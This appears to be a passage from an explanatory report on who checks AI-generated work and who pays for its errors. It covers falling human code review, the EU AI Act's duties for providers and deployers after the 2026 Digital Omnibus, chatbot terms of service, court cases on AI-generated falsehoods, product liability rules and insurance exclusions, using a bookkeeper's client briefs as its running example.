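| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
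| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent. Because there were also 3.1 times as many pull requests, roughly nine times as many changes had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and by that measure was no less diligent. The number that reviewers approved without comment roughly doubled.

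Software quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for, or many earlier human reviews may have added little. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects that nobody has found yet and code that becomes harder to maintain. They studied a single company with many new projects and no limit on AI spending, and treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

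Other research finds little review in open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0 percent of the accepted pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of the code got their pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members, though cautious maintainers would want the opposite. When people do review AI-written code, it may take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8 percent more rounds of review than human-written code. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to acceptance.

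The bookkeeper's firm could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the chatbot lets the firm's ten authors write 20 briefs a week instead of ten, their own comparisons will take ten hours a week instead of five. If the owner allows only the original five, each brief will get 15 minutes, or half of them will get no check at all. The monthly sample can stay at ten briefs, because its precision depends almost entirely on how many are sampled, not how many are sent. But it would be slow to reveal the damage. With errors in 5 percent of drafts and a 70 percent catch rate, leaving half the briefs unchecked raises the share that go out wrong from about 1.5 to about 3.3 percent. With twice as many briefs sent, about 31 wrong ones a year would reach clients instead of seven. The chance that the sample would lead the firm to withdraw the tool would be only about 25 percent in any one quarter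 and about 69 percent within a year. The owner should therefore pay for more review or accept fewer briefs as soon as the volume rises, without waiting for the sample.

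## How the EU AI Act divides duties between providers, deployers and users

The European Union's AI Act makes some checks compulsory, whereas the bookkeeper's firm chose most of its checks and could drop them in a busy month. A company's duties under the Act depend on its role and on what the AI system is for, so one firm can have heavy duties for a tool that ranks job applicants and hardly any for one that drafts client briefs.

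A regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the 2024 Act with effect from July 27, 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. The Act applies to firms outside the EU if people in the EU use the AI's output, so it would probably cover a bookkeeper in London who uses AI to write a brief for a client in Dublin.

### Private and professional use

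Under the Act, a company that has someone else develop an AI system for it still counts as a provider if it offers the system under its own name, even for free. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

That exception depends on the purpose of the use and has nothing to do with the user's skill. If the bookkeeper asks a chatbot at home whether to buy shares in one of the three companies for herself, she is not a deployer and has no duty to assess the tool or check the answer. If she asks about the same company for a client, her firm is the deployer. (If she were self-employed, she would be.)

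The Act sensibly doesn't require private individuals to test software, since most of them can't. But it also gives them little information, because the detailed instructions it requires are for deployers of high-risk systems.

The exception wouldn't cover the two colleagues who draft client briefs on personal accounts, because their purpose is professional. It is less clear who the deployer is, because a firm is hardly using a chatbot under its authority if it doesn't know about it.

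### Which systems are high-risk

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as some medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as education, employment or access to essential services. The entry on hiring covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (quoted in Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*).

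A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task such as putting CVs into a standard format. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which a tool that ranks applicants will almost always do. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for instance to predict their job performance.

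The bookkeeper's brief is not high-risk, because it summarises the public accounts of three companies. It would be high-risk if her client sold to private individuals and wanted a credit score for each, since Annex III includes tools that assess people's creditworthiness.

### What the provider of a high-risk tool must supply

Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers clear instructions that state the tool's purpose, its accuracy in testing, the circumstances that could lower that accuracy, and any foreseeable misuse that could endanger people's health, safety or rights. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the tool works for particular groups of people. The bookkeeper spent an afternoon looking for this kind of information about her chatbot and found little.

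The Act sets no minimum accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level, so a provider could lawfully sell a tool that often misranks applicants if it disclosed the error rate and could defend that rate as appropriate.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. Paragraph 4 lists what an overseer should be able to do:

| Ability | Example for a recruiter |
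|---|---|
| Understand the tool's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Knows that it reads translated CVs poorly, and notices when it rejects all of them |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembers that she may accept a high score too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether a score of 80 means a good match or only a better one than the other applicants |
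| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Interviews someone the tool ranked fiftieth |
| Interrupt the tool or stop it | Halts the ranking and reads the CVs herself |

The provider must make these things possible "as appropriate and proportionate". The article does not require the recruiter to catch any particular share of errors. The second ability is also a weak safeguard, because people in the experiments described earlier accepted wrong answers even when they knew AI makes mistakes.

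The Act requires a second person to check a system's output in only one area, the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. By contrast, a company that uses AI to rank job applicants can reject an applicant after only one person has looked at the ranking.

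### What the employer must do, and when it becomes a provider

A provider can build in a stop button, but only the employer can let the recruiter use it when forty vacancies are waiting. Article 26 therefore requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also:

- follow the provider's instructions
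- make sure that the data it feeds in is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls that data
- monitor the tool, and stop using it and report the problem if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights
- keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell applicants that it is using the tool on them

Public employers, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use the tool.

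Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all the duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A small firm could do the last of these without realising it. If the recruiter's employer has her paste CVs into a general chatbot for ranking instead of buying a recruitment tool, the firm may become the provider of a high-risk system, which needs technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment (a formal demonstration that it meets the Act's requirements). It is debatable whether pasting in CVs is enough to change a chatbot's purpose, but a firm that did it routinely would be taking a considerable risk.

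The chatbot's original provider would have to help the firm by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. If the provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it has no such duty, and the firm would have to meet a provider's obligations without knowing the model as well as the original provider does.

### What remains for everyday drafting

For an ordinary client brief, the provider has to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also has to mark generated text in a way that software can detect. The mark shows where the text came from but doesn't help anyone find errors in it, such as a wrong debt figure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that systems on the market before August 2, 2026 have until December 2 to comply with the marking rule.

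The bookkeeper's firm has to support its staff's AI literacy under Article 4. If it publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as an article about a new tax, it has to disclose that AI wrote the text. It doesn't have to do so if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The disclosure rule doesn't cover a private brief to one client. Data protection law still applies to any personal data in the invoice list.

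These rules do not require anyone to compare the brief's figures with the filings. The firm's second readers, error log and monthly sample are all voluntary under the AI Act.

The table shows what each party owes under the Act, with the duties for the recruiter's tool as they will be once the high-risk rules apply:

| Who owes it | To whom | Bookkeeper with a general chatbot | Recruiter with a ranking tool |
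|---|---|---|---|
| Company behind the model | Maker of the tool, if it is a different company | Basic documentation | The same, plus a written agreement on information and access |
| Provider of the tool | Employer and its staff | Notice that it is an AI | Instructions with accuracy and limits, and a design that people can oversee |
| Employer | Staff | Support for AI literacy | The same, plus competence, authority and support for the overseer |
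| Employer | Provider and authorities | No routine reports | Reports of risks and serious incidents |
| Employer | People affected | Nothing to the client | Notice to applicants, and an explanation of certain decisions on request |
| Employee | Anyone | Nothing | Nothing |

The last row may be surprising, since the employee is the person most likely to see an error. Her duty to check comes from her employment contract and any rules of her profession. Other laws and the firm's contracts mostly determine who compensates the client for a wrong figure.

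### The weaker duty on AI literacy

The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. Until July 2026, Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure "to their best extent" that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The new article requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but not to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" for each person. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, which a firm can meet by making a suitable effort, whatever the result.

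According to Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's proposal went further, removing the duty on companies altogether and only asking the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy. The European Parliament insisted on keeping a duty, and the final article closely follows Parliament's wording.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular. It adds that literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal duties and penalties. Another argument for the change is that "sufficient" was vague, so a firm of twelve people could hardly know whether it had done enough. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the result as pragmatic, though AI Campus offers free courses on AI and so had reason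 to want the duty kept in some form.

The point about priorities is unconvincing. Companies that already prioritize literacy don't need a law, while a company whose errors mostly harm its clients has little reason to prioritize it. The burden can also be small. Training each of the twelve people at the bookkeeper's firm for an hour a year takes 12 hours, about a tenth of the time the firm's other checks take in the first year. And because the new duty requires no particular result, a firm could show everyone a short video and claim to have complied.

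Such a firm might still be in breach, because the measures have to take account of what staff already know and what they use the AI for. A general video about chatbots would be a poor fit for people who summarise company accounts. An hour on the firm's own error log, or the test with planted errors, would fit much better.

The change will probably have little effect on the number of wrong briefs. The old duty only required companies to make their best efforts, and the trial with doctors suggests that people can still be misled by bad advice even after 20 hours of training. The larger loss is that authorities can no longer ask whether staff have learned enough, which is what they should be asking.

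### The delay for high-risk systems

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. Duties for AI in regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028.

According to the preamble, the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late. That is a fair reason for some delay, because a small vendor that has to prove "appropriate" accuracy without a standard may pay for the wrong tests. But in the meantime, job applicants lack the Act's protections against badly designed ranking tools, although data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply. The Commission had proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards, within a maximum period. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but could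 come before the standards are ready.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the requirements will apply to a system already on the market before the deadline only if someone substantially modifies it afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they are not modified. Under the preamble, a vendor that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model under the old rules as long as the design stays unchanged.

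This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements. This incentive may matter less for tools built on language models, because their vendors usually want to replace the underlying model every few months. A new model could well count as a significant change in design, but the preamble doesn't settle that.

### Can a recruiter oversee a general-purpose model?

Article 14 is harder to satisfy when the company that sells the ranking tool did not build the model inside it. Punzi and colleagues, researchers in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examined an example in which another company's language model extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, scores the applicants and helps produce a shortlist. A person makes the final decision.

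One checklist based on the EU AI Act's technical requirements has 94 items, with 488 questions for the tool's provider. Answering them would take 122 hours at an assumed 15 minutes per question, and some answers depend on information that only the model's developer has.

Article 53 requires a model's developer to give companies that build on it an outline of the model, how it was developed and where its data came from. Fuller documentation, including the training methods and main design choices, is for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. A voluntary code of practice largely keeps this division. Article 25 also requires the developer and the provider of a tool built on the model to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. But a small vendor has little bargaining power with a company like OpenAI, and Punzi and colleagues report that the AI Office has not yet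 published the template contract terms that could help.

Some of the five abilities hardly depend on this information. For example, a recruiter can stop the tool or override a score without knowing how the model works. The vendor can learn much about the tool's limits by running it on old applications, as the bookkeeper's firm did with old briefs. Those results may become invalid when the developer updates the model, so the checklist includes questions for vendors about how they would detect such changes and what they would fall back on.

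Interpreting a score is harder. A vendor can delete one item from a CV, such as a gap in employment, and see how much the score changes, even if the model is secret. With an open model, the vendor can also trace which parts of the text influenced the model's internal representation of the CV. Either method can reveal that the tool penalises career breaks, but neither fully explains why one applicant scored 62 and another 71. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this, because it can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong score.

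Overriding the tool has a practical limit too. If 200 people apply and the recruiter sees a shortlist of 20, she can reject weak candidates on the list but can't add strong ones she never sees. Suppose nine of the other 180 deserved a place. If she reads 20 of those 180 CVs at random, she has about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one of the nine. At five minutes per CV, the employer has to give her an hour and 40 minutes for this.

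Punzi and colleagues conclude that the lack of information makes it harder for deployers to oversee such systems. They base this on the text of the Act and a simplified example, and they have not yet tested their checklist with users. The bank would also benefit from the fuller disclosure the paper favours, because it could be the provider of such a tool. Their reading of Article 53 is still persuasive, and knowing more about the training data would help a vendor decide which groups of applicants to test for unfair scores. It would help the recruiter less, because she mainly needs to know how often the tool misjudges applicants like hers, which the vendor can measure without the developer's help.

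Human oversight under Article 14 can probably help a recruiter spot patterns of bad rankings and reverse individual results, if the employer allows enough time. It is much less likely to help the recruiter fully understand a single score. This could become a problem when a rejected applicant uses the right to an explanation in Article 86. The employer can describe what the tool did and what the recruiter considered, but may be unable to explain why the model scored the applicant so low.

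## Terms of service, court rulings and who pays for an unchecked error

A client who acts on a wrong figure will want compensation, not just the explanation that might satisfy a rejected job applicant. Suppose the bookkeeper's brief understates one company's debt, and the client keeps selling to that company on credit and loses $30,000 when it goes bankrupt. Who bears the loss depends on the contracts between the parties, each country's negligence rules, and insurance.

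### What the consumer terms promise

Anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts the provider's terms, and these deal with wrong answers quite directly. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply outside Europe, and OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. They compare with Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) as follows:

| | OpenAI, outside Europe | OpenAI, Europe | Anthropic |
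|---|---|---|---|
| Version | January 1, 2026 | In use in September 2026 | October 8, 2025 |
| Promise about the service | None, "as is" | "Reasonable skill and care" | None, "as is" |
| User's duty | Evaluate output before using or sharing it | The same | Don't rely on output without confirming it independently |
| Most the provider will pay | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | No fixed limit for private use, the same limit for business use | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
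| Who must cover the provider's costs if an outsider sues | Businesses | Businesses | All users |

A bookkeeper who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, which is less than 1 percent of the $30,000. She might not get even that. OpenAI excludes indirect losses such as lost profits, and a payment her firm has to make to a client could well count as indirect. Anthropic excludes direct losses too, as far as the law allows, so its $120 limit matters only if a court refuses to apply that exclusion.

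The last row concerns indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's costs if someone else makes a claim against it. If the client sued OpenAI over the debt figure, OpenAI could ask the bookkeeper's firm to pay for its lawyers and any damages. Private individuals make the same promise under Anthropic's terms.

Providers forbid some uses altogether. Anthropic does not allow users to rely on Claude to buy or sell securities, or to give advice about them. A brief about whether to sell to three companies on credit is probably acceptable, but the same brief would be a problem if the client wanted to use it to decide whether to buy the companies' shares. OpenAI forbids using output about a person to make important decisions about them, including on credit. A bookkeeper who hasn't read these rules could easily break either one.

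In Europe, the purpose of use matters as much under OpenAI's terms as it does under the AI Act. OpenAI accepts responsibility towards private users for loss reasonably foreseeable when they agreed to the terms. A user could argue that wrong answers are foreseeable because they are mentioned in the terms. OpenAI would presumably reply that the user had agreed to evaluate the answers. A bookkeeper in Dublin who uses her personal account for a client brief can't easily argue foreseeability, because an addendum on business use restores the $100 or 12-month limit and the indemnity. It also moves any dispute from her local court to San Francisco, under Californian law.

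*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the consumer terms of six services, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, as they stood on November 6, 2025. None of the six gave any assurance of accuracy or accepted liability for outputs, and all of them made the user liable. Free and paying users got the same terms. Copilot's terms of October 24, 2025, quoted in TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs*, describe the tool as "for entertainment purposes only", although many people use it at work.

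The limits on liability differ more. Google's general US terms of May 2024 capped liability at the greater of $200 or 12 months' fees. Microsoft's consumer agreement of September 2023 capped it at one month's fee, or $10 for a free service. Both companies may have changed these amounts since.

Pandit and colleagues argue that users are left with responsibilities they can't fulfil, because they have no control over the model and get no guidance on how to avoid bad outputs. This is persuasive for copyright, since a user can hardly tell whether a paragraph resembles something in the training data, but less so for the bookkeeper's figures, which she can look up. Their finding that no provider promises any level of quality is also a little unfair to OpenAI, which promises reasonable skill and care in its European terms.

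They also suggest that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive protects consumers from terms that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance to their detriment. If a court agreed, it could strike out a liability limit for someone who used a chatbot to plan her own retirement. The directive would not help the bookkeeper with her client's brief, because she is not acting as a consumer.

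### What a business account adds

A business account protects a firm's data better, but it gives the firm almost no protection against errors in its briefs. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement made the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of outputs. OpenAI promised that the service would match its documentation in all material respects, but this would cover a wrong debt figure only if the documentation included a guarantee of accuracy.

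OpenAI limited its total liability, including for a wrong figure, to 12 months' fees. For a firm with ten accounts at an assumed $30 a month each, the limit would have been $3,600, or 12 percent of the client's loss. The limit did not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or indemnities. The customer had to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the customer's content, so the firm's possible liability for those claims was unlimited.

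According to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, a newer version of this agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers ChatGPT Business as well as larger customers. Some of these clauses may have changed.

Anthropic's terms depend on the plan. Free, Pro and Max fall under the consumer terms, while Teams and Enterprise fall under the commercial terms. A firm that pays for Claude Pro is therefore on consumer terms. The commercial terms make the customer responsible for evaluating outputs, and for deciding where a person should review them, before using or sharing them.

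The one valuable indemnity that providers offer business customers covers intellectual property. In its *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, OpenAI promises to cover claims that a customer's use of an output infringes someone's copyright or similar rights. ConductAtlas reports that under Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025, the company and its customers indemnify each other for intellectual property claims. Microsoft and Google announced similar protection for business customers in 2023.

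OpenAI gives this protection to API customers and to "Enterprise" customers, a group that includes ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare. ChatGPT Business, the plan that a firm of twelve would most likely buy, is not on the list. The protection ends if the customer ignored a relevant citation or safety feature, or if someone modified the output, so a bookkeeper who edits a draft before sending it, as she should, might weaken her firm's position in a copyright dispute.

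Providers have some commercial reason to insure customers against copyright claims but not against wrong figures. The provider chose the training data, so it can estimate the copyright risk. The cost of a wrong figure depends on what a client does with it, and the provider knows nothing about the client. One large loss could exceed what thousands of users pay.

But OpenAI takes the same position on products it sells for financial work. In its service terms, it describes the output of ChatGPT for Financial Services as "for informational purposes only" and tells users to exercise independent professional judgment. Users of tools that act by themselves are responsible for the tools' actions and payments and have to provide oversight suited to the possible consequences. If such a tool pays the wrong supplier, the firm using it has to raise the error with its bank.

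### Munich: Google answers for its own summary

Terms of service bind only the people who accept them. A German publishing house and its subsidiary had not asked Google's AI anything when they found that it was giving other people false information about them. For some searches that included the word "scam", the AI Overview, a summary above the search results, described them as known for dubious business practices and linked them to subscription traps. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the summary had confused them with unrelated companies.

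On May 28, 2026, Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop making these statements (case 26 O 869/26). Google had argued that it only displays other people's information automatically. German courts had accepted this argument for ordinary search links, and a search engine is normally liable for those only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court held that the AI Overview was different because it evaluated the sources, arranged the answer under its own headings and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court attributed the statements to Google because Google had introduced and controlled the system.

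The court also rejected the argument that users could have checked the links. The overview read as a complete answer and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to look further. Google could at least have compared the overview with the pages it was based on. The bookkeeper makes the same comparison when she checks her brief against the filings, but the court expected the provider to make it.

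AI Overviews now end with a small grey notice that AI responses may include mistakes. TCI Law says the judgment does not make clear whether the notice was there at the time, and doubts that it would be enough. The firm suggests a prominent warning at the top as a quick remedy. General warnings seem to change people's behaviour very little, so such a notice might protect Google more than the companies in the summary.

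The ruling is provisional because it came in proceedings for an interim injunction. Unless Google accepts it as final, a court has to examine the case again in full proceedings. Google had a month to appeal to the higher regional court, and TCI Law did not know whether it had appealed. The wider question may reach Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, through a different case. Vetrugno reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that a court in Hamm imposed a similar duty under unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court. He also describes a ruling in Hamburg against a chatbot's invented claim, and one in Frankfurt that accepted such liability in principle.

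Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. That goes further than the Munich case, in which the court ordered Google to stop false statements about two companies but awarded no damages. German law allows such an order even if the defendant was not careless, but a user seeking damages for money lost because of a wrong answer has to prove more.

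### A radio host, an airline passenger and a student adviser's mistake

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, an American court reached nearly the opposite result. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely stated that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl had other documents about the lawsuit, soon found that the claim was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

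The court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, refused to dismiss the claim in January 2024, then gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial on May 19, 2025, so accounts of the case can seem to conflict. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned him during the conversation that it could not open the link he gave it, and OpenAI's terms and interface said that ChatGPT could be wrong.

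Besides citing the disclaimers, the court found that Walters had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages and had not shown that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI would therefore probably have won even with weaker warnings. The case is little guide to how a court would treat a reader who believes the answer and acts on it.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* involved such a reader. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to another page of the website, which said the airline did not give refunds after travel.

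Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information on that page, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

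In China, a user lost a lawsuit over wrong information that an AI app gave him about a university's campus. When he objected, the app generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong and a statement that he could sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan.

The court's decision, which became public in January 2026, held that the app's promise did not bind the company, because an AI system cannot make legal commitments of its own. It also classified the app as a service, not a product. The user therefore had to show that the provider was at fault, which he would not have had to do under the stricter rules for defective products. The court found that the provider had taken reasonable care by displaying warnings in several places and using common techniques to reduce errors. The user had also not proved that the wrong answer caused him any loss.

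| Case | Who complained | Who could have checked | Effect of the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, 2026 | Companies described in the answer | Google, or users who opened the links | None that helped Google |
| *Walters*, 2025 | A man described in the answer | The journalist, who did check | Helped OpenAI show that nobody should have taken the answer as fact |
| *Moffatt*, 2024 | The customer who asked | The airline, or the customer by opening another page | No warning played a part |
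| Hangzhou, 2026 | The user who asked | The user | Helped the provider show that it had taken reasonable care |

Warnings helped in the two cases that the provider won, but so did other facts, especially the lack of proven loss. In Munich, a warning would have been addressed to readers, but the companies harmed had no chance to read it or check anything. Air Canada could easily have checked, because it knew its own refund policy.

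As a user, the bookkeeper is in much the same position as the man in Hangzhou. Her client is closer to Moffatt, since it got its information from a business that could easily have checked it. Her firm would therefore be on the weaker side of both comparisons. These comparisons are limited because the four courts applied different legal systems, the sums were small or zero, and none of the rulings binds a court elsewhere. None of the four cases involved a large financial loss by someone who had relied on a general chatbot.

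### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

Unlike the Hangzhou court, the EU treats software as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove.

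Providers can't use their terms to exclude this liability, so a $100 limit would have no effect on a valid claim. A court may still reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, which could include failing to check the model's output.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
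| Damage to a person's other property | Yes, unless they use it only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless they use it for professional purposes |
| Money lost because a figure was wrong | Not by itself |

Financial losses count if they follow from one of the covered kinds of damage, such as wages lost after an injury. Under the directive's preamble, purely economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. The client's $30,000 is a purely economic loss because nobody was hurt and nothing broke. If the client is a company, it couldn't claim in any case, since only natural persons can. The bookkeeper's firm couldn't claim for ledgers corrupted by an AI tool either, because they are professional data.

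Even when bad advice causes an injury, liability is unclear. The preamble states that information is not a product. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong tip did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs because its software produces the advice, so a claimant could argue that the software is defective. Courts will have to decide whether this difference is enough.

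The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people claim compensation for carelessness under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

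The client would have gained little from it. Drafting a brief is not a high-risk use, and the client would still have needed a national law that allows claims for purely financial loss. Many countries restrict such claims. English courts, for example, generally allow them only if the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. A firm takes on that responsibility when it prepares a brief for a client, but a provider almost certainly does not if it has never heard of the client and disclaims responsibility even towards its own users.

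### Whether insurance covers AI errors

If the provider won't pay, the firm's insurer might. The wrong debt figure would normally fall under professional indemnity insurance, which pays when a professional's mistake costs a client money. Americans usually call this errors and omissions cover. It is easy to confuse with general liability insurance, which mainly covers injury, property damage and some claims such as defamation.

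Some insurers have started to exclude AI from liability policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available for general liability policies from January 2026. The US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. It is broad enough to apply to almost any claim connected with the use of AI.

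In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. Even if regulators agree, most policies may not exclude these claims, and a small firm's existing policy may not mention AI at all. If it doesn't, the insurer would probably treat the wrong figure like any other professional mistake. But the wording can change at renewal, and an owner who renews without reading the policy may not notice.

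Insurers worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. A bookkeeper who misreads a filing harms one client, but an update that makes a popular chatbot confuse fiscal years could lead many firms to send out wrong briefs in the same week. An insurer that covers many of those firms can't rely on premiums from firms without claims to pay for the others' losses.

Special policies for AI errors also exist, such as one that the start-up Armilla began to offer in 2025 through insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy pays if a tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. A firm could not claim for an occasional wrong figure from a tool that had always got a few wrong.

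Even good insurance leaves the firm with part of the loss, and it can weaken the firm's reason to check. If the firm has to pay the first $5,000 of each claim, it bears a sixth of a $30,000 loss. In the earlier example of checking time, a bookkeeper whose firm counted only a sixth of the cost of an error would check each draft for about 3 minutes instead of 12. An insurer could restore some of the incentive by raising premiums after a claim or asking to see the firm's checking procedure.

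The owner should ask the broker, in writing, whether the policy covers financial loss from AI-assisted work, and whether coverage depends on a person having checked the work. If it does, the firm's error log and second readers may matter more for keeping that coverage than for the errors they catch.

### Who can claim for the wrong debt figure

The client will almost certainly claim against the firm first, because the firm promised to do the work and took the fee. The client has to show that the figure was wrong, that it relied on the figure and that it would otherwise have stopped selling on credit. The last point may be hard to prove if the company's difficulties were already in the news.

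If the claim is for negligence, the client also has to show that the firm did not take reasonable care, so it matters whether anyone opened the filing. The firm has a respectable defence if it can show that the author compared all nine figures with it and a second person repeated the comparison, even though both missed the error. It has almost no defence if it sent the chatbot's draft unread. If the contract guaranteed correct figures, careful checking might not be a defence.

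The firm could argue that the filings were public and that the client should have checked them. Air Canada tried a similar argument and lost, and the client can fairly reply that it paid for a summary to avoid reading three filings. The firm would do better to rely on a limit on liability in its engagement letter, if it has one. OpenAI's terms limit its liability in the same way, although courts in some countries will enforce the firm's limit only if it is reasonable.

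| Claim | Likely outcome on a $30,000 loss |
|---|---|
| Client against the firm | The best chance of full compensation, unless the contract limits it |
| Client against the bookkeeper herself | Possible in some countries, but the employer normally pays for an employee's mistake at work |
| Client against the provider | Little chance, since there is no contract and the loss is purely financial |
| Firm against the provider | At most $240 on a personal account or $3,600 on the business accounts, and quite possibly nothing |
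| Firm against its insurer | $25,000 if the policy covers AI-assisted work, nothing if it excludes it |

The figures for the provider use OpenAI's published limits and the fees assumed earlier. The client never accepted OpenAI's terms, so they do not limit what it can claim from OpenAI. But if the client sued OpenAI, the firm could have to reimburse OpenAI under the indemnity. The firm's insurer might refuse to cover this, because many liability policies do not cover obligations a firm takes on by contract.

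If the bookkeeper had used a personal account against the firm's rules, the client could normally still claim from the firm, because she made the mistake while doing its work. The firm might discipline her, but in many countries it would struggle to recover the money from her unless she had been grossly careless.

The result changes if the error harms the company described in the brief. Suppose the draft instead overstates the company's debt, and the client stops supplying it. The company could ask a court to stop the firm from repeating the false figure, and might claim damages for the lost supplies. In Germany, it might also take legal action against the provider, using the same reasoning as the publishing house in Munich. But the company would first have to find out about the figure, which appears only in a private brief to one client.

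## Arguments about how responsibility should be divided

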